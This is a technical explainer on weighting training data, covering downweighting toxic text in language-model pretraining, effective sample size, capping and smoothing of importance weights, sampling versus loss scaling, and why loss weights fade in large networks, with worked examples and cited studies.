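Suppose a neutral opening occurs in 900 clean documents and 100 toxic ones, and each toxic document continues with abuse. Without weighting, the ideal model continues with abuse 10% of the time. If each toxic document has a weight of 0.2, the 100 count as 20, and the probability falls to 20/920, or about 2.2%.

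If an opening occurs only in toxic documents, and all of them have weight 0.2, the numerator and denominator both shrink to a fifth, so the weight cancels and the ideal continuation doesn't change. The same is true for a weight of 0.01. The table shows the probability of a toxic continuation for three openings.

| Documents that share the opening | Weight 1 | Weight 0.2 | Hard removal |
|---|---|---|---|
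| 900 clean, 100 toxic | 10% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 100 clean, 900 toxic | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| 1,000 toxic | 100% | 100% | Undefined |

In the mixed cases, a weight of 0.2 divides the odds of a toxic continuation by five. After the neutral opening, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 45, which makes a toxic continuation rare. After the hostile opening, odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 5, so a toxic continuation is still more likely than not. To bring the probability down to 1%, a developer would need a weight of about 0.09 for the neutral opening and 0.001 for the hostile one.

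Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed the cancellation in a more general setting in 2000. Covariate shift occurs when inputs become more or less common but the probability of each output given the input stays the same. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3* that the ideal model also stays the same. A model that predicts the true probabilities has the lowest possible expected loss on every input, so it remains the best however often each input occurs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of such problems, ordinary unweighted training finds the best predictor for the new mixture of inputs, and that no other method can improve on its error rate by more than a constant factor. Both results require a model that can represent the true probabilities.

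Downweighting can therefore preserve a model's understanding of toxic contexts. Recognizing slurs and distinguishing threats from jokes helps a model predict how a hostile thread will continue. An ideal model trained with downweighted text predicts such threads as well as it would without downweighting, so these abilities remain useful. This is the best theoretical reason to expect downweighting to preserve recognition better than removal does.

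For the same reason, downweighting may not stop a model from answering toxic prompts with toxic text. In the ideal case, it makes toxic text less likely after openings that also appear in clean documents, but has no effect after openings that appear only in toxic ones. Post-training can still teach the model to respond differently.

The outcome also depends on which documents the filter flags. Suppose 1,000 threads open with the same insult, and a moderator objects in 100 of them. If the filter flags only the other 900, giving flagged threads a weight of 0.2 raises the probability of the moderator's reply from 10% to 36%. If it flags all 1,000 because each contains the insult, the probability stays at 10%. A filter that distinguishes toxic pages from topical ones, as Mendu and colleagues proposed, could therefore improve the model's replies to abuse as well as save useful text.

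A weight that varies with the classifier's score doesn't cancel completely. Under the earlier formula, 1 − 0.8*s*, a document scored 0.6 has weight 0.52 and one scored 0.9 has weight 0.28. If an opening occurs equally often in both kinds of document, the share of continuations from the lower-scoring kind rises from 50% to 65%. The ideal model would still continue with objectionable text, but more of it would be text with lower classifier scores.

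With perfect hard removal, no training document contains the toxic opening, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so it can't be used to predict how the model will respond to that opening. The training data then set no target for the response, which depends entirely on how the model generalizes from other text. The model might respond as it would to an ordinary angry message, or it might misread the insult.

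### Limited data, capacity and training

The cancellation assumes unlimited data, unlimited model capacity, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. Real training meets none of these conditions.

Almost every long passage in a corpus occurs only once, so a model can't learn its predictions by counting documents with the same opening. It has to combine evidence from similar passages. Clean text, which keeps its full weight, therefore influences predictions in toxic contexts, probably more so as the weight on toxic text falls. So downweighting may reduce both toxic replies to toxic prompts and the model's understanding of those prompts more than the formula suggests.

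Limited capacity has the same effect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to points on a curve. The line can't fit every point, and the weights help determine which points it fits poorly. Similarly, a language model that is too small to predict all its training text well will tend to make larger errors on the text with less weight.

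The length of training matters too. Byrd and Lipton trained neural networks to classify photographs as cats or dogs, scaling down the loss on one class by a factor of up to 256. These weights strongly affected the networks early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images labeled as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. Reducing the number of training images in one class had a lasting effect, and scaling the loss to compensate didn't undo it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a replication, also found that the effect of the weights faded.

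The importance weights had little effect because these networks could classify every training image correctly, without sacrificing accuracy on one class for the other. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this behavior mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The weights regained some of their effect when Byrd and Lipton added a penalty on large parameters, which keeps a network from fitting the data so closely.

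Byrd and Lipton saw the same fading when they trained a language model to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, but only after more than 100 passes through the data, rather than the usual three or four. Pretraining typically makes one pass or a few, and even an ideal model can't predict every next token with certainty. Scaling down the loss is therefore likely to have more effect in pretraining than it did at the end of these experiments, though none of them measured what a language model learns from downweighted toxic text.

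## Keeping weights from becoming unstable

A weight below 1 limits how much any one text can influence a model, but a developer may need weights well above 1 when the text that matters is scarce. For example, if a filter has removed nearly all the toxic text, restoring its original share means giving each remaining document a large weight, and those few documents can dominate the result. Statisticians have several remedies, most of which trade some accuracy for stability.

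### How a few large weights inflate the variance

In symbols, the importance weight of a text *x* is

$$w(x)=\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}$$

where *f*(*x*) is its probability in the target population and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the sample. Researchers use such weights to estimate averages over a target they can't sample from directly, as *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains. They often divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that only the ratios matter, as in the weighted loss.

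Suppose 0.5% of a corpus of 1,000,000 documents is toxic and a developer wants to raise the share to 5%. The importance weight is 0.05/0.005, or 10, for a toxic document and 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955, for any other. Weights of about 10.5 and 1 have the same ratio and give the same mixture.

To see what such weights cost, take a weighted average of independent values that all have variance σ². Its variance is σ²Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)², while the variance of a plain average of *n* values is σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish defined in 1965:

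$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If nine of ten people have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 11, the sum of the weights is 20 and the sum of their squares is 130. The effective sample size is 20²/130, or about 3. One person has 55% of the total weight, so the average is about as precise as one based on three people.

The table applies the formula to corpora of 1,000,000 documents.

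| Objectionable documents | Weight on each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 968,000 |
| 50,000 | 0 (removal) | 950,000 |
| 5,000, weighted up to a 5% share | 10.5 | 711,000 |
| 100, weighted up to a 5% share | 526 | 39,000 |

In the second row, the weights add up to 960,000 and their squares to 952,000, so the effective sample size is 960,000²/952,000, or about 968,000. It differs from the total weight of 960,000, which was called the effective size of the corpus in the first worked example, because it also depends on how unequal the weights are.

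The last row shows how quickly the cost grows when text is scarce. If a group of *n*₁ documents receives a share *s* of the total weight, and the other *n*₂ documents receive the rest, then

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}=\frac{s^2}{n_1}+\frac{(1-s)^2}{n_2}$$

If 100 documents together have a 5% share, the first term is 0.000025, about 28 times the second. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from those 100 documents, so adding more clean text would hardly reduce it.

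Large weights also make training steps uneven. Training software updates a model after each batch, which is a small group of documents. If 0.5% of documents are toxic and each has a weight of 10.5, a batch of 200 contains one toxic document on average. About 37% of batches contain none, and another 37% contain exactly one, which receives 5% of the batch's weight. But about 8% of batches contain three or more, which together receive about 14% of the weight or more. Toxic text's share of the weight is therefore right on average but varies widely from step to step.

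### Precision is not usefulness

The effective sample size would still be 968,000 if the developer had given a weight of 0.2 to 50,000 recipes instead of 50,000 toxic pages. The formula uses only the weights, and its result is always highest when they are equal, so a developer can't use it to decide whether toxic text should have a weight of 1, 0.2 or 0.

In surveys, researchers give extra weight to the kinds of people who seldom reply, so that the results describe the right population. Kish's formula approximates how much this increases the variance. Little and Vartivarian point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that the formula doesn't measure the reduction in bias, which is the main reason for weighting. Mean squared error, the variance plus the square of the bias, includes both. Little and Vartivarian also note that the formula works well only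 when the characteristic behind the weights is weakly related to the outcome, whereas toxicity is strongly related to most of the outcomes a developer would test here.

The effective sample size for the whole corpus can also hide what happens to one kind of text. Taken alone, 50,000 toxic documents have an effective sample size of 50,000 whether each has a weight of 1, 0.2 or 0.01, because equal weights cancel. Keeping a random 20% of them cuts it to about 10,000, and removing them all cuts it to zero. This favors scaling the loss over sampling for preserving variety, although effective sample size measures the precision of an average, not how much a neural network learns.

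Researchers calculate the effective sample size from the same sample whose reliability they want to check, so a sample that happens to miss every rare, heavily weighted item can have nearly equal weights and a high effective sample size. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) cite a similar warning against relying on such estimates and propose a different check.

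### Stabilizing, capping and changing the target

Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduced stabilized weights to a wide audience of medical researchers. Their running example is AZT, an HIV drug whose use depends on how ill a patient is. A plain comparison of treated and untreated patients would confuse the effect of the drug with the effect of the illness. The standard inverse weights, which divide by the probability of the treatment received, separate the two. If *A* is the treatment and *L* is the patient's condition, the ordinary and stabilized weights are

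$$w=\frac{1}{P(A\mid L)},\qquad sw=\frac{P(A)}{P(A\mid L)}$$

Giving a patient an ordinary weight of 4 has the same effect as adding three more copies of that patient to the study. A stabilized weight is the ordinary weight multiplied by the overall share of patients who received the same treatment as that patient, so the stabilized weights average 1.

Suppose a study has 500 sicker patients, of whom 90 take the drug, and 500 healthier ones, of whom 10 do. The ordinary weights for treated patients are 5.6 if they are sicker and 50 if they are healthier. Stabilizing multiplies these weights by 0.1, the share of all patients who take the drug, which gives 0.56 and 5. Across all 1,000 patients, stabilizing raises the effective sample size from 138 to 844. But among the 100 treated patients it stays at 36, because all their weights are multiplied by the same number.

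This is why Robins and colleagues found that stabilized weights don't help when a model estimates a separate average for each treatment. The imprecision then comes from a lack of information in the data. Stabilized weights do help when the model assumes some pattern across treatments, such as a smooth relationship between 16 possible doses and the chance of recovery. The weighted estimate is unbiased in either case if the researchers have measured everything that affects both treatment and outcome and estimated the probabilities correctly.

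Rescaling every weight in a training corpus by the same factor does not change the weighted loss, because that loss is divided by the total weight. The importance weights of 10 and 0.955 average 1, but their effective sample size is still 711,000.

Capping sets an upper limit on the weights, and sometimes a lower limit too, while keeping every observation. Stephen Cole and Miguel Hernán described a common version in 2008, in which researchers set the limits at percentiles of the weights:

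$$w'=\min\{\max(w,\,q_{\text{low}}),\,q_{\text{high}}\}$$

Limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles raise the smallest 5% of weights to the lower limit and reduce the largest 5% to the upper one. Tightening the limits step by step shows how much the estimate depends on extreme weights. When both limits equal the median, all the weights are the same and the analysis is unweighted.

Overlap weights avoid extreme values in another way. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, give each person a weight equal to the probability of receiving the opposite treatment. If *e* is the propensity score, a treated person gets 1 − *e* and an untreated person gets *e*, so no weight can exceed 1. These weights are a special case of a general formula:

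$$w_{\text{treated}}=\frac{h(x)}{e(x)},\qquad w_{\text{untreated}}=\frac{h(x)}{1-e(x)}$$

The function *h* defines the target population. Setting *h* = 1 targets everyone in the study and gives the ordinary inverse weights. Setting *h* to 1 for people with moderate propensity scores *e* and 0 for everyone else trims the sample. Setting *h* = *e*(1 − *e*) gives overlap weights, the same soft weighting of the population that Crump and colleagues had derived.

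To compare these methods, suppose the drug has no effect and that 30% of the sicker patients and 10% of the healthier ones die. The last column of the table gives the average difference in death rate that a researcher would find.

| Weights | Effective number of treated patients | Healthier patients' share of treated weight | Healthier patients' share of untreated weight | Apparent effect on deaths |
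|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 54% | +8.9 points |
| Ordinary inverse weights | 36 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Stabilized weights | 36 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Stabilized, capped at the 5th and 95th percentiles | 93 | 18% | 50% | +6.4 points |
| Overlap weights | 99.7 | 12% | 12% | 0 |

Capping improves precision here but brings back most of the original bias, because the treated group is again sicker than the untreated one. Overlap weighting is nearly as precise as using no weights and keeps the two groups comparable. However, healthier patients now make up only 12% of the population the estimate describes, instead of 50%. If the drug affected healthier and sicker patients differently, the estimate would hold only for the new population.

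Li and colleagues argue that the new population is often more interesting than the original, since it consists mainly of the kinds of people who currently receive either treatment in substantial numbers. Crump and colleagues had treated it as a fallback for studies that couldn't answer the original question. Crump's view fits the developer of a public assistant better, since users decide what to ask.

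Capping looks especially bad in this example because the rare patients are so few and so different, but simulations show the same trade-off. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* compared survival curves across 1,000 simulated datasets with no caps, caps at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and caps at the 5th and 95th. It reports that capping could make the curves less variable but also biased them, because people with extreme weights often belong to groups in which one treatment is rare but informative.

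Capping the propensity score has a similar effect. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, a treated person with a score of 0.01 gets a weight of 20 instead of 100. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* notes that this creates asymptotic bias, which more data won't remove. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* points out that variance shrinks as samples grow, which weakens the case for a fixed cap. It describes its own cutoff at the 95th percentile as somewhat arbitrary and says capping is likely to help little when the weights are not extreme.

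A percentile cap could undo the upweighting of rare text. In the corpus with 5,000 toxic documents, 99.5% of documents have a weight of 1, so the 99th percentile is also 1. Capping there would reduce the toxic documents' weight from 10.5 to 1, which would return their share to 0.5% and raise the effective sample size to its maximum of 1,000,000.

### Caps that grow with the sample

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, proposed a cap that rises as the sample grows. The capped weight is

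$$w'=\min(w,\tau),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{n}$$

for weights that average about 1. Let *h*(*x*) be the quantity whose average the researcher wants. Capping then introduces a bias of

$$b=-\int_{f>\tau g} h(x)\,\bigl(f(x)-\tau g(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

This is the part of the target that the cap cuts off, and it shrinks to zero as τ grows. The variance is at most τE[*h*²]/*n*, where the expectation is over the target, so it also shrinks to zero as long as τ grows more slowly than *n*. Setting τ to the square root of *n* satisfies both conditions, so the estimate approaches the right answer even when the uncapped weights have infinite variance. Like other weighting methods, this one works only if the sample can contain every item that matters to the average.

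Ionides tested the rule on a bell-shaped target sampled from a narrower bell curve, so the few values in the tails got large weights. A cap of about *n*^0.25 eventually caused too much bias, while *n*^0.75 reduced the variance too little. A cap of *n*^0.5, the square root, performed nearly as well as the best possible cap.

For 1,000,000 documents, the square root is 1,000, so the rule doesn't change the importance weight of 10, or even the weight of 500 needed when only 100 documents are toxic. It would take effect only if fewer than 50 documents had to supply 5% of the mixture. The rule limits the most extreme weights but still allows the large loss of precision shown in the earlier table.

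Vehtari and colleagues found that the square-root cap can be too severe in simulations, and proposed a method that adapts to the weights. Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with values from a smooth curve fitted to them. For *S* weights, the method smooths the largest *M*, where *M* is the smaller of 0.2*S* and 3√*S*, rounded down. With 4,000 weights, *M* is 189. The fitted curve is a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold *u*. It has a scale σ and a shape *k*, and a larger *k* means that extreme values are more common. In order of size, the *z*-th of the *M* weights becomes

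$$w'_z=u+\frac{\sigma}{k}\left[\left(1-\frac{z-\tfrac12}{M}\right)^{-k}-1\right]$$

or the largest original weight, if that is lower. Suppose the method smooths five weights and the fit gives *u* = 10, σ = 5 and *k* = 0.5. The new weights are 10.5, 12.0, 14.1, 18.3 and 31.6. If the largest original weight was 90, it falls by almost two thirds but remains the largest.

Vehtari and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of several target and sample distributions in a simple example. Smoothing always had a lower error than leaving the weights unchanged. It also had a lower error than the square-root cap, except at intermediate sample sizes in one setting. In a setting with heavier tails, smoothing had less bias than the cap but slightly more variance.

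The fitted *k* also indicates when the estimate may be unreliable. For samples larger than about 2,000, the software issues a warning if *k* exceeds 0.7. The limit is stricter for smaller samples, such as 0.5 for 100 weights. The check is based on the tail of the weights, where instability usually begins.

When a developer gives every toxic document the same weight, the largest weights don't vary, so there is nothing to smooth. In a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, smoothing would apply to the largest 3,000 weights. If 5,000 toxic documents all have a weight of 10.5, those 3,000 weights are identical. Smoothing becomes relevant when a model estimates a different weight for each document.

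Such estimates can vary enormously for long texts. For instance, a developer could divide the probability one language model assigns to a document by the probability another assigns to it. If the first model's probability is 1% higher at each token, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Estimating weights from a few broad features is less exact but much more stable. OpenAI used this approach for images.

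### How OpenAI reweighted a filtered dataset

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered the training data for its 2022 image generator. Classifiers removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate the company's content policy.

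To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, but it also unexpectedly showed a stronger bias toward men. When asked for pictures of a chief executive, the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have contained more sexualized images of women and that the classifiers may also have been biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two explanations.

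Counting words in the captions confirmed the shift. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI then gave the remaining images importance weights to make their distribution match that of the unfiltered dataset. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images are cats, and doubling the loss on each dog restores the balance.

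Real images don't come sorted into such groups, so the company trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, with equal numbers of examples from each. The weight was

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier assigns an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Because the two sources supply equal numbers of examples, this ratio estimates how much more common such images were before filtering, which is the importance weight.

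OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a linear probe on a small image model. If the filter removes 5% of the data, every surviving image is 0.95 times as common in the unfiltered dataset as in the filtered one, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would be useless because it would give all the survivors the same weight. A weaker classifier recognizes only broad kinds of image, so it raises the weight of ordinary pictures that resemble those the filter removed.

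After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, its output on the biased examples became much closer to the unfiltered model's. OpenAI acknowledges that word counts are only a proxy for bias, and they measure the data rather than the model's images. Reweighting also couldn't restore the harmless images that the filter had removed by mistake.

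A developer could try the same repair on text. C4's word list filtered one dialect more heavily than another. Giving the surviving pages in the more heavily filtered dialect a weight of about 1.6 would undo that gap, and a weight that small would cause little instability. The developer would still have to identify those pages reliably.

### Why downweighting toxic text is different

OpenAI deleted explicit images to change what the model learned, then used weights to limit the side effects. Those weights had a known target, so the company could check whether they had worked. A weight of 0.2 on toxic text has no such target, so no dataset can show whether 0.1 would be more accurate. The developer is choosing a new mixture, and only tests of the resulting model can show whether the choice was good.

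Capping an importance weight at 5 when it should be 10 introduces bias because the weighted data no longer represent the target distribution. Choosing a weight of 0.5 for toxic text instead of 0.2 isn't biased in this sense, since the choice of weight defines the target. Methods for stabilizing weights therefore can't show which of those two weights to use.

Instability is also much less of a concern when every weight is between 0 and 1. Squaring such a weight never makes it larger, so the sum of the squares can't exceed the sum of the weights. It follows that

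$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\ \ge\ \sum_i w_i$$

The effective sample size is always at least the total weight, which is at least the number of documents that keep full weight. By this measure, downweighting some documents therefore never loses more precision than removing them.

But the guarantee is weak if most of the corpus has a low weight. If 900,000 documents have a weight of 0.01 and 100,000 have a weight of 1, each document in the smaller group counts 100 times as much as one in the larger group, and the effective sample size is only about 119,000. Quality scores, which can downweight most of the web, are more likely to cause this than a toxicity filter that flags 5% of it.

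Large weights can also return when a developer reverses an earlier decision to downweight text. If the developer sampled the 50,000 objectionable documents at a rate of 0.2 and then gives the sampled documents a weight of 5 to compensate, the effective sample size falls from 960,000 to about 833,000. If the developer had kept all 50,000 and scaled down their loss, resetting their weights to 1 would give an effective sample size of 1,000,000.

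## Sampling text less often or scaling down its loss

Sampling objectionable text at a rate of 0.2 and scaling its loss by 0.2 have the same average effect on each training step, but they differ in compute and noise. Researchers have disputed whether scaling the loss has any lasting effect on a large network.

### The same average with different noise

After each batch, the training software computes a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and uses it to adjust the parameters. Each document contributes its own gradient to the total.

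Suppose a batch contains 50 objectionable documents, and document *i* has gradient *g*ᵢ. Scaling multiplies each gradient by *w*. Sampling multiplies it by a random number *b*ᵢ, which is 1 with probability *w* and 0 otherwise. The average of *b*ᵢ is *w*, so the expected total is the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i b_i\,g_i\right]=w\sum_i g_i$$

If 50 objectionable documents are given a weight of 0.2, sampling them less often trains the model on about 10 of them at full loss, while scaling down the loss trains it on all 50 at one fifth of the loss.

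The noise depends on the squares of the weights. Under sampling, the average of *b*ᵢ² is still 0.2, while under scaling the squared weight is 0.04. If the 50 gradients have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the expected squared length of their sum is 10 under sampling and 2 under scaling. If they all point the same way, the sum always has length 10 under scaling, but under sampling its length depends on how many documents are drawn and has a standard deviation of 2.8.

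This difference has little effect on the whole batch when objectionable text is rare. If the batch also contains 950 clean documents with unrelated gradients of length 1, the totals are 960 and 952. The larger difference is that scaling down the loss exposes the model to five times as many distinct objectionable documents as sampling less often does.

Sampling text less often uses less computation than scaling down its loss, because processing a document takes the same computation whatever its loss weight. In the example corpus of 1,000,000 documents, sampling skips 40,000 and saves 4% of the computation for one pass. *DomainPilot* (2026) points out that changing the sampling rates during training can disrupt data loading and leave processors idle, whereas a loss weight affects only the loss calculation. A developer who fixes the rate in advance can avoid this by dropping the documents before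 training starts.

### Why most comparisons favor sampling

Most published comparisons of sampling and loss scaling test raising the weight of scarce data instead of lowering the weight of unwanted data. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) calculated the gradient noise when both methods process the same number of examples. If a group makes up a share *p* of the data and should count for a share *q*, its contribution to the noise is proportional to *q* under sampling and *q*²/*p* under scaling. The table applies these formulas to two earlier examples, assuming gradients of equal length.

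| Goal | Group's noise, sampling | Group's noise, scaling | Total noise, sampling | Total noise, scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.2 on the 5% that is objectionable | 0.010 | 0.002 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Raising toxic text from 0.5% to 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the downweighted text contributes a fifth as much noise with scaling as with sampling. Total noise is still 3% higher with scaling, because sampling replaces the dropped documents with clean ones. In the second row, the upweighted text contributes ten times as much noise with scaling as with sampling.

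Large weights can also make training unstable. An and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter, whose best value is 1. The examples that pull it toward 1 make up 10% of the data but should count for 60%, so each has a weight of 6. At the learning rate (step size) they use, an example with a weight of 1 would move the parameter halfway to 1. An example with a weight of 6 moves it three times the distance to 1, so the parameter ends up twice as far away on the other side. A parameter that starts at 1.1 soon moves to a worse solution at −1. Weights between 0 and 1 shorten the steps, so they don't cause this overshooting.

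*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared sampling with loss scaling on translation models trained on 600,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs and 56 million English–Czech ones. At the strongest setting, Romanian counted for about 29% of the training instead of 1%. The models learned Romanian faster with sampling, though both methods eventually reached the same loss on new sentences. But sampling repeated the scarce Romanian text many times, and when the other language was French, strong settings made the model overfit and begin to do worse on new Romanian sentences. Sampling to downweight text carries the opposite risk, because it discards text instead of repeating it.

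### What the optimizer does to the weight

In plain stochastic gradient descent, each step is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. Scaling a document's loss by 0.2 is therefore the same as using a fifth of the learning rate for that document. Language model developers usually use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If a developer multiplies every loss by 0.2, the gradient and the average both shrink to a fifth of their size, and the step stays the same. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states this property formally, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero.

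Scaling down the loss on only some documents still reduces their influence when training with Adam, because Adam rescales the combined gradient. Suppose clean documents push a parameter up by 1 and objectionable ones push it down by 2, so the parameter moves down. If the objectionable documents get a weight of 0.2, their push shrinks to 0.4 and the parameter moves up. Adam changes the size of that step but not its direction. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) similarly reports that Adam left the relative weights of the data sources unchanged in forecasting models.

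Parameters that only objectionable text affects are an exception. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes a network with a separate output layer for each of two tasks. Scaling up one task's loss made the updates to its output layer ten times as large under plain gradient descent, but didn't change them under Adam. A language model has no separate layer for toxic text, but it has a separate embedding (a list of numbers) for each token it reads. If a slur appears only in documents with a weight of 0.2, the gradient for its embedding is always a fifth of its normal size, and Adam would largely cancel the reduction. The model might then learn to represent the slur about as quickly as without downweighting. This is an inference from the two-task experiment, which wasn't about toxic text.

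Gradient clipping, which limits the length of a gradient, can also interfere with downweighting. Clipping the gradient of a whole batch preserves the relative weights inside it, but clipping each document's gradient separately may not. With a limit of 1, a document's gradient of length 10 is clipped to length 1. Giving the document a weight of 0.2 reduces its gradient to length 2, which is still clipped to 1. Clipping before scaling avoids this.

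Clipping can even eliminate the influence of a rare group. In an example adapted from *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), 10% of training examples pull a parameter toward −10 and the rest pull it toward 0. The average loss is lowest at −1. If the software clips gradients at the 90th percentile of their lengths, the rare examples pull no harder than the others, and a parameter that starts above 0 settles at 0. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that clipping can cause this kind of bias whenever gradients are noisy enough relative to the limit. If objectionable text is rare and produces unusually large gradients, clipping may reduce its influence more than the developer intended.

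### Repeated passes over the data

When training makes several passes, the developer can draw the sample once or redraw it for each pass. The table shows how this choice affects the 50,000 objectionable documents in the example corpus over four passes.

| Method | Distinct documents used | Total readings | Weight per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling once and reusing the selection | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
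| Sampling again for each pass | About 29,500 | 40,000 | 1 |
| Scaling the loss | 50,000 | 200,000 | 0.2 |

The total weight is 40,000 in every row. Reusing one selection probably carries the greatest risk of memorization, because the model trains on the same 10,000 documents four times at full weight. Redrawing the sample recovers much of the variety without extra computation.

### The objection that weights stop mattering

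In Byrd and Lipton's image classifiers, the effect of loss weights faded over 1,000 passes through the training data, which suggests that scaling the loss may be pointless in a large network. They compared 17 weightings, using the majority vote of nine networks for each. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The effect also faded when they used the Adam optimizer and when they deliberately mislabeled 5% of the training images.

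The reason lies in what happens after a classifier gets every training example right. An example's margin *m* measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes. For a large margin, the cross-entropy loss, which is also the loss used in next-token prediction, is about *e*^(−*m*). Multiplying it by a weight gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as adding 1.6 to the margin. A network that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its parameters, which increases all the margins. An extra 1.6 makes a large difference to a margin of 2 but hardly any to a margin of 100. Eventually the boundary depends only on the positions of the examples nearest to it.

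The effect of the loss weights can fade slowly. For linear classifiers, Xu, Ye and Ruan proved an upper limit on the remaining effect after *t* steps, which shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*. Halving the limit reached after 1,000 steps would take 1,000,000 steps in total.

Loss weights change what a network learns first, before their effect fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it could tell all four digits apart by step 70. In a simplified model of this process, weighted and unweighted training ended at the same solution.

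Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the objection to weights that change during training. They proved that in linear models with more parameters than examples, and in very wide networks, weighted and unweighted training end at nearly the same model if the training error falls to zero. A penalty on large parameters changes this result only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The proof also requires every weight to stay above zero. Under these conditions, giving an example a weight of 0.01 eventually produces almost the same model as giving it a weight of 1, but removing the example can produce a different one. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing images had a lasting effect.

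Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the weights' fading effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. If the loss falls with the margin *m* like 1/*m* instead of *e*^(−*m*), a weight of 0.2 multiplies the margin by 5 instead of adding 1.6, so its effect doesn't fade as margins grow. In their image experiments, such a loss raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points over weighted cross-entropy. Stopping training early also restored some of the weights' effect under cross-entropy.

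### Whether the objection applies to pretraining

The objection depends on the model fitting its training data almost perfectly. Networks can memorize unpredictable data, as Byrd and Lipton's did with mislabeled images, so the unpredictability of language doesn't rule this out. The number of passes over the data matters more. In a single pass, a model sees each document once, so it has little opportunity to memorize most of them, and its loss stays well above zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved that when a linear classifier can't separate part of its data, the weights given to examples still determine the solution for that part, however long training lasts. Pretraining with one or a few passes is closer to this case.

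Heavy repetition could make the objection relevant again. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares one pass over 96 billion tokens with 96 passes over one billion. Removing weight decay, which keeps parameters small, did not harm standard language models in the single pass but badly damaged them in the repeated runs. Weight decay works similarly to the penalty that partly restored the effect of importance weights in Byrd and Lipton's networks, although *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* reports that the penalty did so only when the classes were balanced.

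*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from language models that loss weights can have a large effect on the finished model. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general text for every token of mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics, without changing the data, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 27.67% to 38.59%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40% to 32.27%.

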